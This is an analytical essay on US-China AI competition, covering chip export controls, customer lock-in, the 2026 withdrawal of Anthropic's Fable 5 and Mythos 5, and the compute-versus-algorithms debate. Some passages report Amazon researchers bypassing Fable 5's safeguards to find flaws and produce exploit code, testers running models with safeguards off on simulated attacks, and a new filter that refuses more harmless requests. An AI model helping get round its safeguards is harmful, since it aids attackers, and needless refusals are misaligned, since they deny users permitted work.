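Chan says American controls have slowed Chinese AI for now but may speed up Chinese chipmaking in the medium and long term, because they led Beijing to make self-sufficiency in chips a priority. He cites a Nikkei report that Chinese factories aim to increase production of advanced chips fivefold within one to two years. Memory production may grow even faster. In SemiAnalysis figures used by Epoch AI, CXMT, China's largest memory maker, goes from 5,000 wafers a month for high-bandwidth memory at the end of 2025 to 100,000 in 2028.

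Customers also help a chip designer by finding faults. Epoch AI describes how leading AI developers push Nvidia's chips to their limits, which shows Nvidia what to fix in its software and in its next designs. DeepSeek tried to train a model on Ascend chips and went back to Nvidia's after even Huawei's engineers couldn't complete a training run. The failure presumably taught Huawei a lot. If Chinese developers could buy all the Nvidia chips they wanted, fewer of them would tolerate the faults in Huawei's.

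The idea that American sales would prevent such a build-up faces two serious objections. One is that China's effort began before the controls. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) points out that Beijing launched its Made in China 2025 plan and its national chip fund years earlier. Anthropic benefits from the controls, but Chan gives a similar history, including a 2014 plan to lead every major part of the industry by 2030. The fund's third phase, worth $47.5 billion, came in May 2024, after the controls, and nobody can say how much of it Beijing would have spent without them.

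The other objection is that if Washington removes the guarantee by allowing sales, Beijing can restore it, as it did by steering buyers away from the H200. Investors in a Chinese memory factory therefore have more reason to watch Beijing's policy than Washington's.

If Huawei can use only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, Epoch AI expects it to produce about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028, around 1 percent of Nvidia's output. In Epoch AI's optimistic scenario, Huawei produces 12 to 18 million in 2030. That is 14 to 20 times its 2026 output, but still less than a fifth of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce in 2028. Such growth would greatly increase what Chinese developers could train and run, but it would barely reduce Nvidia's lead in world markets.

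Money also becomes less useful as the memory shortage eases. In Epoch AI's model, Nvidia's advantage over Huawei in usable memory shrinks from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028 if Huawei relies on Chinese suppliers. But over the same period, Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory grows from nearly 3-fold to 9-fold. That is mainly because Chinese factories can't make circuits as dense as TSMC's, and having more customers won't get those factories the machines they need.

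### When compute limits sales

The market-share argument holds that sales lead to better technology. But model developers often need compute before they can make sales, because a company can sell only as much AI as its chips can run.

Several developers reached that limit in 2025. In February, DeepSeek stopped API customers from adding credit to their accounts, citing a shortage of server capacity. That month, OpenAI released GPT-4.5 only to programmers and to subscribers on its most expensive consumer plan. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on X that the company was "out of GPUs" and would extend the model to cheaper plans once more arrived. In July, Anthropic announced weekly limits for subscribers after some ran its coding tool around the clock. Anthropic's case is less clear, since a company that charges a flat fee would want to limit its heaviest users even if it had spare chips.

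A developer short of chips can also serve each user more slowly. Each time a chip reads the model's weights, it can generate a token for many users at once. Larger batches produce more tokens per chip but make each user wait longer. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* lists large batches among the ways Chinese companies have adapted to scarce chips. It also reports that DeepSeek's use of Huawei chips delayed the training of its next model. Poor chips and software seem to have caused that delay, so it isn't evidence of a shortage of inference capacity.

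According to the Council on Foreign Relations, DeepSeek has repeatedly called compute its biggest constraint, most recently in a December 2025 technical paper. Anthropic quotes an executive at a Chinese cloud company who called the effect of American chips "huge, really huge". Chinese companies that want to buy Nvidia's chips have some reason to say this, but admitting it to customers and investors is also awkward.

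The shortage had not ended by 2026. In Nvidia's August call, Kress said that compute, rather than technology or customer demand, was limiting the growth of frontier developers. Nvidia sells compute, so she had an interest in saying this, but Anthropic's decision to rent a whole data centre from SpaceX, a direct competitor, supports her claim.

Prices are weaker evidence of a chip shortage. Several Chinese developers were reportedly raising prices in August 2026, as one would expect in a shortage, but OpenAI had just sharply cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna. Better chips and software keep lowering the cost of producing a token, so a developer can cut prices even while it is short of chips.

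When developers have to turn customers away, their market shares depend partly on how much compute they have. An American developer with a high share of revenue may have the best model, or it may just have had enough compute to serve more customers. So when compute is short, revenue share isn't independent evidence against the compute measure.

### How far customers pay for the next model

Sales alone don't appear to finance the technical lead in models. In 2024, OpenAI's revenue covered about half of its spending on compute, and investors paid for much of its next system. The company reportedly earned about $3.7 billion, and Epoch AI estimated that it spent about $7 billion on compute, mostly for research and training.

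Developers' revenue has grown enormously since then, but so have their plans. Kress said in August 2026 that frontier developers were growing faster than their finances could support. Nvidia has agreed to guarantee up to $105 billion in connection with an Ohio site that OpenAI will lease, which suggests that OpenAI's own credit wasn't enough for the project's backers. Nvidia is also working with six investment firms to raise more than $500 billion from outside investors for AI infrastructure.

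Venture capital is another large source of money. By Nvidia's figures, investors put over $400 billion into AI companies in the first half of 2026, and the companies spend roughly 70 percent of it on compute. That would be about $280 billion, compared with Nvidia's data-centre revenue of $164 billion in the six months to July. The companies will spend the money over several years, and some of it will go to other suppliers, but the sum is large enough that investors are clearly paying for much of the build-out.

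Some of the money Nvidia invests in AI developers comes back to it as revenue. If Nvidia invests $10 billion in a developer that spends it all on Nvidia's chips, Nvidia's revenue rises by $10 billion before any user has paid for anything. Kress acknowledged that some people would call its support for developers circular financing, but said the risk was limited because other customers could use the chips if a developer failed. She expected developers that need Nvidia's financial backing to contribute roughly a quarter of its business the following year. Nvidia's sales are therefore partly a result of its own spending, which makes them a poor measure of global demand for American AI.

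Chinese developers have much less money from either source. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI companies together earn about 10 percent as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do. Alibaba plans to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years, Chan notes, while Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone. Chan blames both limited capital and export controls for China's shortage of compute. The Council on Foreign Relations mostly blames the controls and argues that Chinese cloud companies invest little because they can't get enough chips to fill large data centres. If the Council is right, higher sales abroad would do little for Chinese developers until they could buy more chips.

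Revenue still matters, because investors are paying now for sales they expect later. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese telecoms expert, told Global Times that the next round of chip orders would depend on how much customers earn from AI once their data centres are running. If customers earn less than expected, investors will put in less money, and developers will have to pay for more of their compute from sales. Nvidia would then have chips to spare, and selling them to China could bring in revenue it could not earn elsewhere.

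## Whether customers are locked in and whether that gives power over them

Even if extra sales add little to research at a company as rich as Nvidia, they could still give the United States an advantage if customers find it too costly to switch suppliers and Washington can use their dependence.

### When a customer is locked in

A customer stays with its supplier as long as

saving per year × years considered < cost of switching

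The saving is the yearly value to the customer of switching to a better or cheaper rival. Few AI buyers look many years ahead, because new chips or models may change how suppliers compare before the savings from a slow switch cover its cost.

Suppose a company spends $20 million a year renting Nvidia chips and could do the same work on a rival's chips for $15 million. If it plans two years ahead, it expects switching to save $10 million in rent. But rewriting and testing its software would take 50 engineers one year at $300,000 each, or $15 million. So the company stays with Nvidia, though it pays a third more than the rival charges.

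If AI coding tools let 15 engineers do that job in a year, switching costs $4.5 million and the company gains $5.5 million by leaving. Any cut of more than a third in the switching cost would have made leaving worthwhile.

Nvidia could keep the customer by lowering its price. Before the tools arrived, it could charge up to $7.5 million a year more than its rival without losing the customer. Afterwards it could charge only $2.25 million more, so it would have to cut its price to about $17 million. Its market share would stay the same, even though it had lost 70 percent of its hold over the customer.

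The savings from switching grow in proportion to a customer's spending, but the cost of rewriting software grows much more slowly. A company spending $2 billion a year on the same terms would save $1 billion over two years. It could pay fifty times as much to switch and still save money. Lock-in should therefore be weakest among the largest buyers, who own most of the world's AI compute.

### CUDA and the cost of changing chips

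The best-known source of lock-in in AI is CUDA, the software platform Nvidia released in 2007 for programming its own GPUs. A GPU has thousands of small arithmetic units, and a programmer must divide a calculation among them and keep them supplied with data. CUDA provides a language for doing this, a compiler that translates the code for the chip, and libraries of ready-made routines for common jobs such as multiplying matrices.

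Most AI programmers use a framework such as PyTorch, which calls Nvidia's routines for them, so they never write CUDA code themselves. If a rival supplies matching routines, much of the same program will run on its chips with few changes. Code that specialists have tuned by hand for one kind of chip takes the most work to move. Its speed depends on details such as how much data fits in the memory closest to the arithmetic units, so a literal translation may give correct answers on another chip and still be too slow to use.

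AI tools suit this rewriting because it has a clear test, which is whether the new code gives the same answers as the old and runs fast enough. They are less useful when the problem is in the rival's compiler or the network between its chips, which the customer usually can't change.

The largest developers have already shown that they can at least partly leave Nvidia. Google trains its Gemini models on its own TPUs, and Anthropic uses TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips alongside Nvidia's. A supplier with enough money can in effect pay a customer's switching costs. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (Grogan, 2026) describes how Amazon invested $8 billion in Anthropic, which committed to buying Trainium chips.

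These moves don't reduce America's share of the market, because Google and Amazon are American too. CUDA ties customers to Nvidia, but for that to give the United States power over them, they must be unable to switch to another country's chips. Outside China, the main obstacle to switching is that Huawei makes so few chips. If Huawei could fill large orders abroad, CUDA would matter more, but big customers could overcome it much as Google and Anthropic have.

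Chinese companies have been moving from Nvidia to Huawei under pressure from the US and Chinese governments. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) points out that Washington restricted Nvidia's sales, and Beijing discouraged developers from buying Nvidia's H200 even though it was better than the domestic chips. Nvidia's share of the Chinese market fell from 55 percent in 2025 to 34 percent in the first half of 2026.

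Customers didn't choose this freely, but it shows that they can bear the cost of switching when they have to. The cost was high for DeepSeek, which failed to train a model on Huawei's chips and returned to Nvidia's. But a company that has rewritten its software for Ascend chips doesn't have to pay for that work again. If it also maintains its CUDA code, it can buy from whichever supplier is cheaper.

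This supports the case for selling to China, because each year without Nvidia's chips makes Chinese developers less dependent on CUDA. But American permission to sell won't restore that dependence if Beijing keeps telling companies to buy Chinese chips.

### How easily customers change models

Most businesses use hosted models, which run on servers that the developer or a cloud company controls. The customer's software sends a request over the internet and gets an answer back. Many developers accept requests in the format OpenAI introduced, so changing models can take only a few lines of code. Testing the new model takes more work. A company may have spent months adjusting its instructions to suit one model, and those instructions may not work as intended with another.

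Cloud companies and routing platforms make switching even easier. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that Chinese open-weight models went from less than 2 percent of tokens on OpenRouter in late 2024 to about 61 percent of usage among the top models in 2026. The two figures may not cover the same set of models, and OpenRouter's customers are unusually ready to switch. Even so, a shift that large shows how quickly customers can move when switching is very easy.

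Evidence about ordinary business customers comes mostly from commercial data. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) cites figures from Ramp, a company that handles corporate spending, showing that Anthropic passed OpenAI in number of business customers for the first time in April 2026. OpenAI's early lead evidently didn't keep businesses away from Anthropic. The figures don't show how many of these businesses left OpenAI and how many now pay both companies.

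Anthropic's accounts are consistent with its customers being locked in, but also with their being free to leave. Sacra, a research firm that summarised Anthropic's stock-market filing, puts the company's net revenue retention at about 900 percent, meaning that customers from a year earlier were spending about nine times as much. Before the filing, PitchBook (2026) had estimated 140 to 170 percent, and argued that contracts hold business customers more firmly than habit holds consumers. But customers may be spending more because they find the model useful, and they may have increased their spending with OpenAI just as fast.

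Prices are better evidence of whether customers are locked in. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that price cuts on new models and contractual discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters of 2026. A supplier whose customers couldn't leave would have less reason to offer discounts. But the reduction was only about 3.5 percent of the quarter's revenue, so competition was not forcing Anthropic to give up much revenue.

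Customers who run open-weight models themselves aren't locked in to a model supplier, and they can keep the version they have for as long as their hardware lasts. If they switch models, they lose what they spent on any extra training, but they can reuse most of their servers. However, *The US Just Switched Off Anthropic's Frontier Model*, by the consultancy Futurum Group, warns that many businesses can't easily take on the security and maintenance involved in running a model.

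Lock-in ought to be strongest where a model is part of a larger product or a government system. An agency may need new security approvals and a new contract before it can switch models. The American military is a test of this. In February 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, as Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) reports from the company's prospectus. By mid-June the Department of War said it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows to other suppliers, according to Fortune (2026).

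The department was in a public feud with Anthropic and had a strong incentive to make the move sound easy. It didn't define "workflow", and it may have started with the simplest ones. But if the figure is even roughly right, one of the world's most heavily regulated customers replaced most of its use of a leading model in about four months. The department also said it would no longer rely on a single AI provider, which should make switching again easier.

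So customers are more locked in to chips than to models, and small chip buyers are more locked in than large ones. On this evidence, a large share of the model market is a poor predictor of whether customers will still be there in two years.

### Power from controlling a hub

A customer can be free to change suppliers and still be vulnerable if all the good suppliers are in one country. The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman published the best-known account of this kind of power in 2019. They observed that global networks often run through a few hubs, and that a state with authority over a hub can cut an adversary off (the "chokepoint effect") or watch what passes through (the "panopticon effect"). Their examples were financial messaging and internet infrastructure.

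Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) argue in *Sovereign by necessity?* that this account fits frontier AI models, although the hub is now a handful of products and the cloud services that deliver them. The fifty top-ranked models in the index they cite all come from the United States or China.

On this account, a country's power over customers comes from legal authority over something they can't replace. Market share is only a rough sign of how hard that thing is to replace. No single developer dominates the use of models, but an export order can make competing companies act together. Woodward and Rogoyski cite reports that other leading American developers have already let the government approve customers for their most advanced systems.

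Whether a government can cut customers off also depends on what they already have. Access to a hosted model can end within hours, but a delivered chip keeps working, so the supplier can withhold only software updates, repairs and the next generation. Downloaded weights are even harder to take back, because the customer can copy them. Beijing could stop Chinese developers from publishing their next models, but the current ones would stay in use around the world.

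A hosted service also lets its provider monitor customers. Anthropic required customers of its Fable 5 model to let it keep their data for 30 days to detect misuse. Such records could be useful to an intelligence agency, although nothing published about Fable 5 shows that one has used them. When a customer runs an open-weight model on its own servers, the developer gets no such records.

How much a cut-off harms a country depends on how good the next-best model is. In July 2026, British and American government testers had the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3 attempt a simulated attack on a company network. Woodward and Rogoyski report that it completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the strongest closed models, with their safeguards switched off, succeeded six or seven times in ten. A country that lost access to the American models would therefore be much worse off in demanding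 cyber work. It would often lose little in sorting security logs or reviewing code, because those jobs don't require a frontier model.

A government can win concessions without cutting anyone off, as the United States did with the United Arab Emirates. The Emirates accepted American export conditions and limits on its cooperation with China in return for American help with a planned five-gigawatt AI campus. But it did so to get chips it did not yet have. Washington's power came from controlling future supplies of scarce compute, and it might have had just as much power if the Emirates had never bought an American chip.

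### The withdrawal of Mythos and Fable

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They are the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has stronger safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 went to a small group of organisations for defensive cyber work. Three days later, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, a notice that particular exports now require a licence. The requirement covered any transfer of either model to any foreign person, including foreigners living in the United States.

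The letter arrived at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon and took effect immediately, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone, including customers who used them through the big cloud platforms. Anthropic's older models stayed available.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used it to find software flaws. In one case, the model also produced code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic says every other model it tested, including much weaker ones, could produce the same demonstration, though the company had an obvious interest in that result.

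On 26 June, the department allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations. A spokesman told Fortune (2026) that the department had worked "to ensure America remains the global leader in AI while safeguarding our security." The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available again the next day. In return, Anthropic promised to look for security risks and cooperate with the government, DW reports. It also offered the government early access to future models and computing power for testing.

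Lawyers noted that the US government had never before used export controls to stop access to a running model. Earlier controls covered chips or the transfer of weights, and the government hadn't generally treated foreigners' remote use of American software as an export.

The order proved that Washington can cut off access to Fable 5, but it is weaker evidence of power over customers, because the model had been on sale for only three days. Some businesses had already built it into their work and had to stop mid-task, but few could have become dependent on it in that time, and they could switch to an older Anthropic model or a competitor's.

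Washington also did not ask foreign governments for anything in return for access. The concessions came from Anthropic, an American company already subject to American law. The order took Fable 5 away from American users too, and a threat is less believable when carrying it out would hurt the country making it. If developers learn to check nationality reliably, a future government could cut off foreigners with much less harm to the United States.

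### How other governments reacted

G7 leaders met at Évian, France, the following week. President Emmanuel Macron told them it was good that American officials recognised the dangers of frontier models, but called the order a "strictly nationalist" reaction, Newsday (2026) reports. He warned that American AI companies could lose value if they switched access on and off, and promised more money for French AI. According to Silicon Canals, he and India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, asked what would happen to an economy that relied on models a foreign government could turn off.

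Macron also wanted access. He explored ways for "trusted partners" to use the most advanced models, according to Bloomberg Government's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026). Such a scheme would let Washington set conditions for becoming a partner, which would give it the bargaining power it did not use in June.

Politicians elsewhere in Europe drew the same lesson about dependence. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, called AI capability the central question for national defence (Nolan, 2026, *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble*). Aura Salla, a Finnish member of the European Parliament, said Europe couldn't keep building on technology that a foreign government could switch off overnight. Her German colleague Sergey Lagodinsky wanted the EU to pool computing power with countries such as Canada and Australia.

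The European Commission proposed a package of laws on technological sovereignty on 3 June, nine days before the order. The Commission aims for about €422 billion of investment over ten years but hasn't settled where the money will come from. Only around a tenth of cloud contracts would have to meet a strong European standard. The order may help the package pass, but Europe was already worried about its dependence.

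### Whether customers left

Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that the order sent customers to America's competitors. The day after the order, the Chinese developer Z.ai released its open model GLM-5.2 and advertised access without borders. A day later, the city government of Rio de Janeiro published a model based on Alibaba's Qwen. The Japanese developer Sakana promised "frontier capability without the risk of export controls".

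Two of the rival releases, however, were already on their way when the order came, according to a report in The New Stack quoted by the news aggregator FeedBagel. The developers could change their advertising at short notice, but they must have started on the models much earlier. The rise of Chinese models on OpenRouter had also begun in late 2024, so the order can't explain most of it.

Anthropic's sales show no mass departure of customers. Its revenue rose from $11.6 billion in the second quarter to $17 billion in the third, which began on the day Fable 5 returned. Growth slowed from 144 percent to 47 percent, but price cuts may explain part of that, and such rapid growth rarely lasts. Anthropic doesn't break down its published figures by country, so losses in Europe could go unseen. It warned investors that similar orders could follow and damage its reputation with customers.

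A few months may also be too short to see the effect, because governments plan digital infrastructure over several years. Three months before the order, Muhaj and Kennedy (2026) argued in *The AI Race Will Be Won in the Market* that such buyers avoid suppliers with unstable access rules. If they are right, the losses will appear as contracts that American companies fail to win in 2027 or 2028.

Woodward and Rogoyski compare the situation to satellite navigation. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000 and afterwards kept the ability to deny it in a crisis. That possibility was enough to make Europe, Russia and China spend tens of billions of dollars between them on their own systems (Galileo, GLONASS and BeiDou), even though the Europeans were close allies and had American assurances.

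Many phones now use several satellite navigation systems at once. GPS still has an enormous number of users, but losing it would harm most of them far less than it would have in 2000. The United States has therefore lost much of the power that came with GPS's market share. The same could happen in AI if foreign companies keep paying for American models but have an open-weight model ready as a backup.

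Such a reserve costs much less than a satellite system. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that building enough capacity to run open-weight or licensed models for government and essential services would cost a country between tens of millions and the low hundreds of millions of dollars. A government with this capacity can refuse many demands if it can accept a somewhat weaker model. Almost no country could train its own frontier models, which would cost billions.

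Much of the money that governments spend on AI independence will still go to American companies. Of the national AI projects in an index by the think tank CNAS, about 70 percent have a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those partners are American. A European government that replaces a hosted American model with its own data centre will probably fill it with Nvidia chips. That would raise the American share of the chip market, but Washington could no longer cut off the service overnight.

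### Influence without a cut-off

Supporters of market share can reply that threatening to cut customers off is the crudest way to use their dependence, and that a supplier gains most by being reliable. Muhaj and Kennedy argue that widely used systems shape how programmers work, how organisations store data and what governments ask for when they buy. Other companies then adapt to those choices, which makes the original supplier harder to replace.

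The withdrawal led to a small example of power over customers. To satisfy the Commerce Department, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 percent of the time, but also refuses harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. When Fable 5 returned, the filter applied to users everywhere. Anthropic and Washington had changed what programmers in Paris or Delhi could do with the model, without Washington having to threaten any of them.

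This influence works only while customers accept the supplier's choices, and rivals can weaken it by copying those choices. OpenAI's request format became close to a standard, but rivals adopted it too, so customers can now leave OpenAI more easily. Nvidia has kept more of the benefit of CUDA because it ties the software to its own chips.

American policy is also moving away from the kind of dependence that would let Washington cut customers off. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, told an AI summit in India that American companies could build infrastructure for other countries, and added, "They build it; it's yours." If Washington keeps that promise, buyers may well choose American technology and keep building to American standards, but they will own the machines and Washington won't be able to switch them off.

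Open-weight models give their developers less control over defaults. The developer decides how the model behaves on release, and many users will never change it. But anyone with the skill and computing power can retrain it, as Cursor and Thinking Machines did with Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Moonshot can cite those products as evidence of its reach, but it no longer decides what their models refuse to answer.

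## Whether more compute produces better models

Supporters of the compute measure can accept that customers often leave and that Washington has only modest power over them, because their case depends on what American developers do with their own chips. That case holds only if more compute produces better models, or at least more AI work, and if the American lead in compute lasts.

### Heim's case for total compute

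Lennart Heim, who argues for total compute as the measure, accepts that rivals can match individual models. He noted in a RAND piece that even American companies use only a fraction of their compute to train frontier models, so a rival with far fewer chips can find enough for one project.

In ChinaTalk's *AI Geopolitics in the Age of Test-Time Compute*, an interview from around the end of 2024, Heim described how a chip shortage compounds. A developer with fewer chips runs fewer experiments and learns less. It might support only 1 million users instead of 10 million. Fewer users bring in less data and revenue, so the developer can buy fewer chips for its next model.

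Heim also gave two reasons why compute would matter more over time. Models that reason before answering produce many more tokens, so a reply that once took a second might take ten, and the chips can't serve anyone else in the meantime. Models also increasingly help engineers with AI research, so some of the "virtual employees" that extra compute supports would work on the next model.

Suppose two developers have equally good models, but one has 1 million chips and the other has 100,000. Each uses half its chips to serve users and half to run research agents, and one chip can serve 20 users or run one agent. Their models would get the same benchmark score, even though the larger developer can serve 10 million users and run 500,000 agents, while the smaller can serve 1 million users and run 50,000 agents.

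This arithmetic is based on the number of workers, but ten times as many workers may not produce ten times as much. Agents working on the same research problem will repeat some of each other's work, and companies may run out of tasks worth paying for. Heim's conclusion still holds if some work is wasted in these ways, but a tenfold lead in compute could produce only a threefold lead in useful work.

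In the same interview, Chris Miller, who wrote a history of the chip industry, objected that renting GPUs reportedly cost less in China than in the United States in 2024, and that the big Chinese technology companies other than ByteDance weren't steadily increasing their investment in AI infrastructure. Either China had enough chips or its companies didn't want many. This objection has since weakened, because Chinese demand for AI chips exceeded supply by mid-2026.

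### How little compute most Claude models needed

The more common argument for compute, unlike Heim's, depends on compute improving the best models. There is now strong evidence against it from a company that supports it. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress had dominated the recent growth in model capabilities. He added that Anthropic had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, and that public estimates had usually been too high.

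The figure includes reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and learns from how well it did. Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, confirmed this on X, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. McCandlish also said better training methods let a model perform better with the same compute or less, as 自由時報's *AI變強不必一味堆晶片！Anthropic揭Claude進步關鍵在演算法* (2026) reports.

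The word "most" allows for exceptions. Replying to backslashN, commenter Vladimir Nesov pointed out that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may have used more than 10²⁶ operations. The most capable model may therefore have needed a much bigger training run than Kaplan's figure suggests.

Kaplan's statement carries weight because it is inconvenient for Anthropic, which campaigns for tighter chip controls. In its *2028* paper in May, Anthropic wrote that most gains in AI capability had historically come from simply using more compute. Both statements could be true if compute's share of those gains has changed in recent years. But *2028* used the older pattern to argue about the next two years, and Kaplan's account makes that pattern a less reliable guide.

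Chinese developers could carry out a training run of 10²⁶ operations. If each H100-equivalent has a peak of 10¹⁵ operations per second and runs at 40 percent utilisation, 50,000 of them could finish the run in 58 days. Huawei's Horinger site could finish it in about 37 days. Barath Harithas thought the decisive question was whether one Chinese developer could gather enough chips, and one could gather enough to train most of the Claude models of 2026.

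The same arithmetic makes Anthropic's purchases look odd. The company could have finished such a run in about two and a half days with all the chips that Epoch AI estimates it was using in December 2025. Yet *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* reports that it spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

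Serving customers takes much of that compute, and research takes much of the rest. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. His two claims are consistent if Anthropic needs a lot of compute to discover a better method but much less to train a model with it.

If so, the size of a developer's biggest cluster matters less than the total computing power it can use for research. Many experiments don't need to exchange data with each other, so a company can spread them over several sites. A Chinese developer could therefore use scattered chips, including smuggled ones and those rented in Malaysia, more effectively for these experiments than for one enormous training run.

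Export controls would also work more slowly than many of their supporters expect. A Chinese developer short of chips could still train a good model this year, but it could test fewer ideas for next year's. Ideas cross borders much more easily than data centres, so a lead in research compute lasts only as long as the leading developer can keep its discoveries secret. Heim called new ideas "compute multipliers" and told ChinaTalk that someone could leave a San Francisco party with a large one.

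### Whether better algorithms need large experiments

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., December 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a model that takes 6 × 10²⁶ operations to train today would take 10²⁶ a year from now. A developer with a sixth of the compute could then match today's best models by using the newer methods.

Some of the sixfold gain may come from using more compute, so compute may be a stronger advantage than that figure suggests. Many methods are scale-dependent, which means they help little in small training runs and a lot in large ones. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example in which mixture of experts, a design that uses only part of the model for each token, makes a run of 10²⁰ operations 1.1 times as efficient and a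 run of 10²⁵ operations four times as efficient.

Researchers who found one method and then bought more chips would see its measured efficiency gain rise from 1.1 to 4. Someone who measured the gain at both sizes might conclude that the researchers had kept finding better methods. According to Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, a paper on the origins of algorithmic progress argues that much of the apparent progress arose in this way. The paper's evidence includes experiments on the change from LSTMs, an older kind of network, to transformers, which today's language models use.

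Tom Davidson thinks the effect on companies' own figures is small. He guesses that companies compare each new method with one from a few months earlier, and that their training runs don't grow much in that time. He wants companies to publish the data that would show how large the effect is.

An opposite bias leads analysts to credit compute with some gains that come from software. As clusters grow, engineers have to work hard just to keep the chips as busy as before. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* points out that a company whose utilisation stays constant appears from the outside to have made no algorithmic progress, only to have bought more chips. The division between compute and software is therefore uncertain.

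How well a method works can depend on the size of the training run, and this helps the leader more than it hinders a follower. A developer that has only enough compute for small experiments may reject a good method because it looks useless, or even harmful, at that size. But if an American company publishes the method or an employee takes it to a competitor, the follower can skip the experiments and use it in one full-sized run.

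How much a shortage of research compute slows a developer depends on how well researchers can make up for it. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

The exponents are assumptions. Under them, a developer with researchers as good as the leader's but a tenth of the compute progresses at about 35 percent of the leader's speed, because 0.1^0.45 is about 0.35.

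AI agents make research progress depend more on compute because they run on chips. If agents did all the research, a developer with a tenth of the compute would also have a tenth of the labour, and its progress would fall to a tenth of the leader's. Using its own models' ratings, Anthropic estimates in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that Claude led 26 percent of the company's research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1 percent in February. If that share keeps rising, Heim's argument about agents will become a reason to expect more compute to produce better models as well as more work.

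The evaluation organisation METR estimated that AI caused 80 percent of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's research. Tadepalli thinks AI's share is less than half after accounting for the extra research compute Anthropic probably added to keep its faster researchers supplied. On this view, AI made the researchers more productive, but Anthropic needed more chips to benefit from this.

### Measuring the gap in months

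If a tenfold shortage of compute cut progress to 35 percent of the leader's speed, a Chinese developer building only on its own discoveries would fall almost eight months further behind every year. The measured gap has not grown that fast.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's testing centre for AI models, has produced the most useful series of measurements. It uses a statistical method to estimate each model's ability and each task's difficulty together, from the record of which models solved which tasks. A model that scores 400 points higher than another has ten times the odds of solving a task, which would raise a 50 percent chance of success to 91 percent. CAISI then compares each Chinese model with American models released earlier.

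In November 2025, CAISI found that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking was the best Chinese model so far but still trailed the leading American ones, although Heim had expected Chinese developers to catch up that year. In April 2026, CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro and put it about eight months behind the frontier. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) then found that GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June, was about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which came out six months earlier. On cyber tests, GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6, which was only four months older.

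Britain's AI Security Institute also found a shrinking gap, with open-weight models four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten at the start of 2025, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Dan Wang's estimate of six to nine months in November 2026 is at the upper end of these results but consistent with most of them.

These are gaps between release dates, so they don't measure how far ahead an American company's unreleased models are, or how long a Chinese company waited before releasing its own.

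The choice of tests also matters a great deal. CAISI gives these scores, in percent:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS AIME (school competition mathematics) | 98.6 | 97.1 | 100.0 | 99.5 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing real software faults) | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
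| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |

On the public mathematics and science tests, all four models score so close to the maximum that any gap between them seems to have closed. PortBench is harder, and CAISI keeps it private, so developers can't train on its questions. GLM-5.2 scored about half as much on it as the best American model. Z.ai had described the model's coding ability as between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but CAISI found it significantly below even Opus 4.6 on this test.

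The same lag in months also represents a larger gap when progress speeds up. If efficiency improves sixfold each year, seven months of algorithmic progress is equivalent to having about 2.8 times the compute. If progress were twice as fast, it would be equivalent to about eight times. The difference in what the models can do could therefore grow even if the lag stays the same.

China's share of company-owned AI compute fell in this period, while British testers saw open-weight models get closer to the frontier. This counts against a simple version of the claim that more compute means better models. Smuggled and rented chips, which ownership figures leave out, explain some of the mismatch, and borrowed knowledge may explain more.

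### Kimi K3

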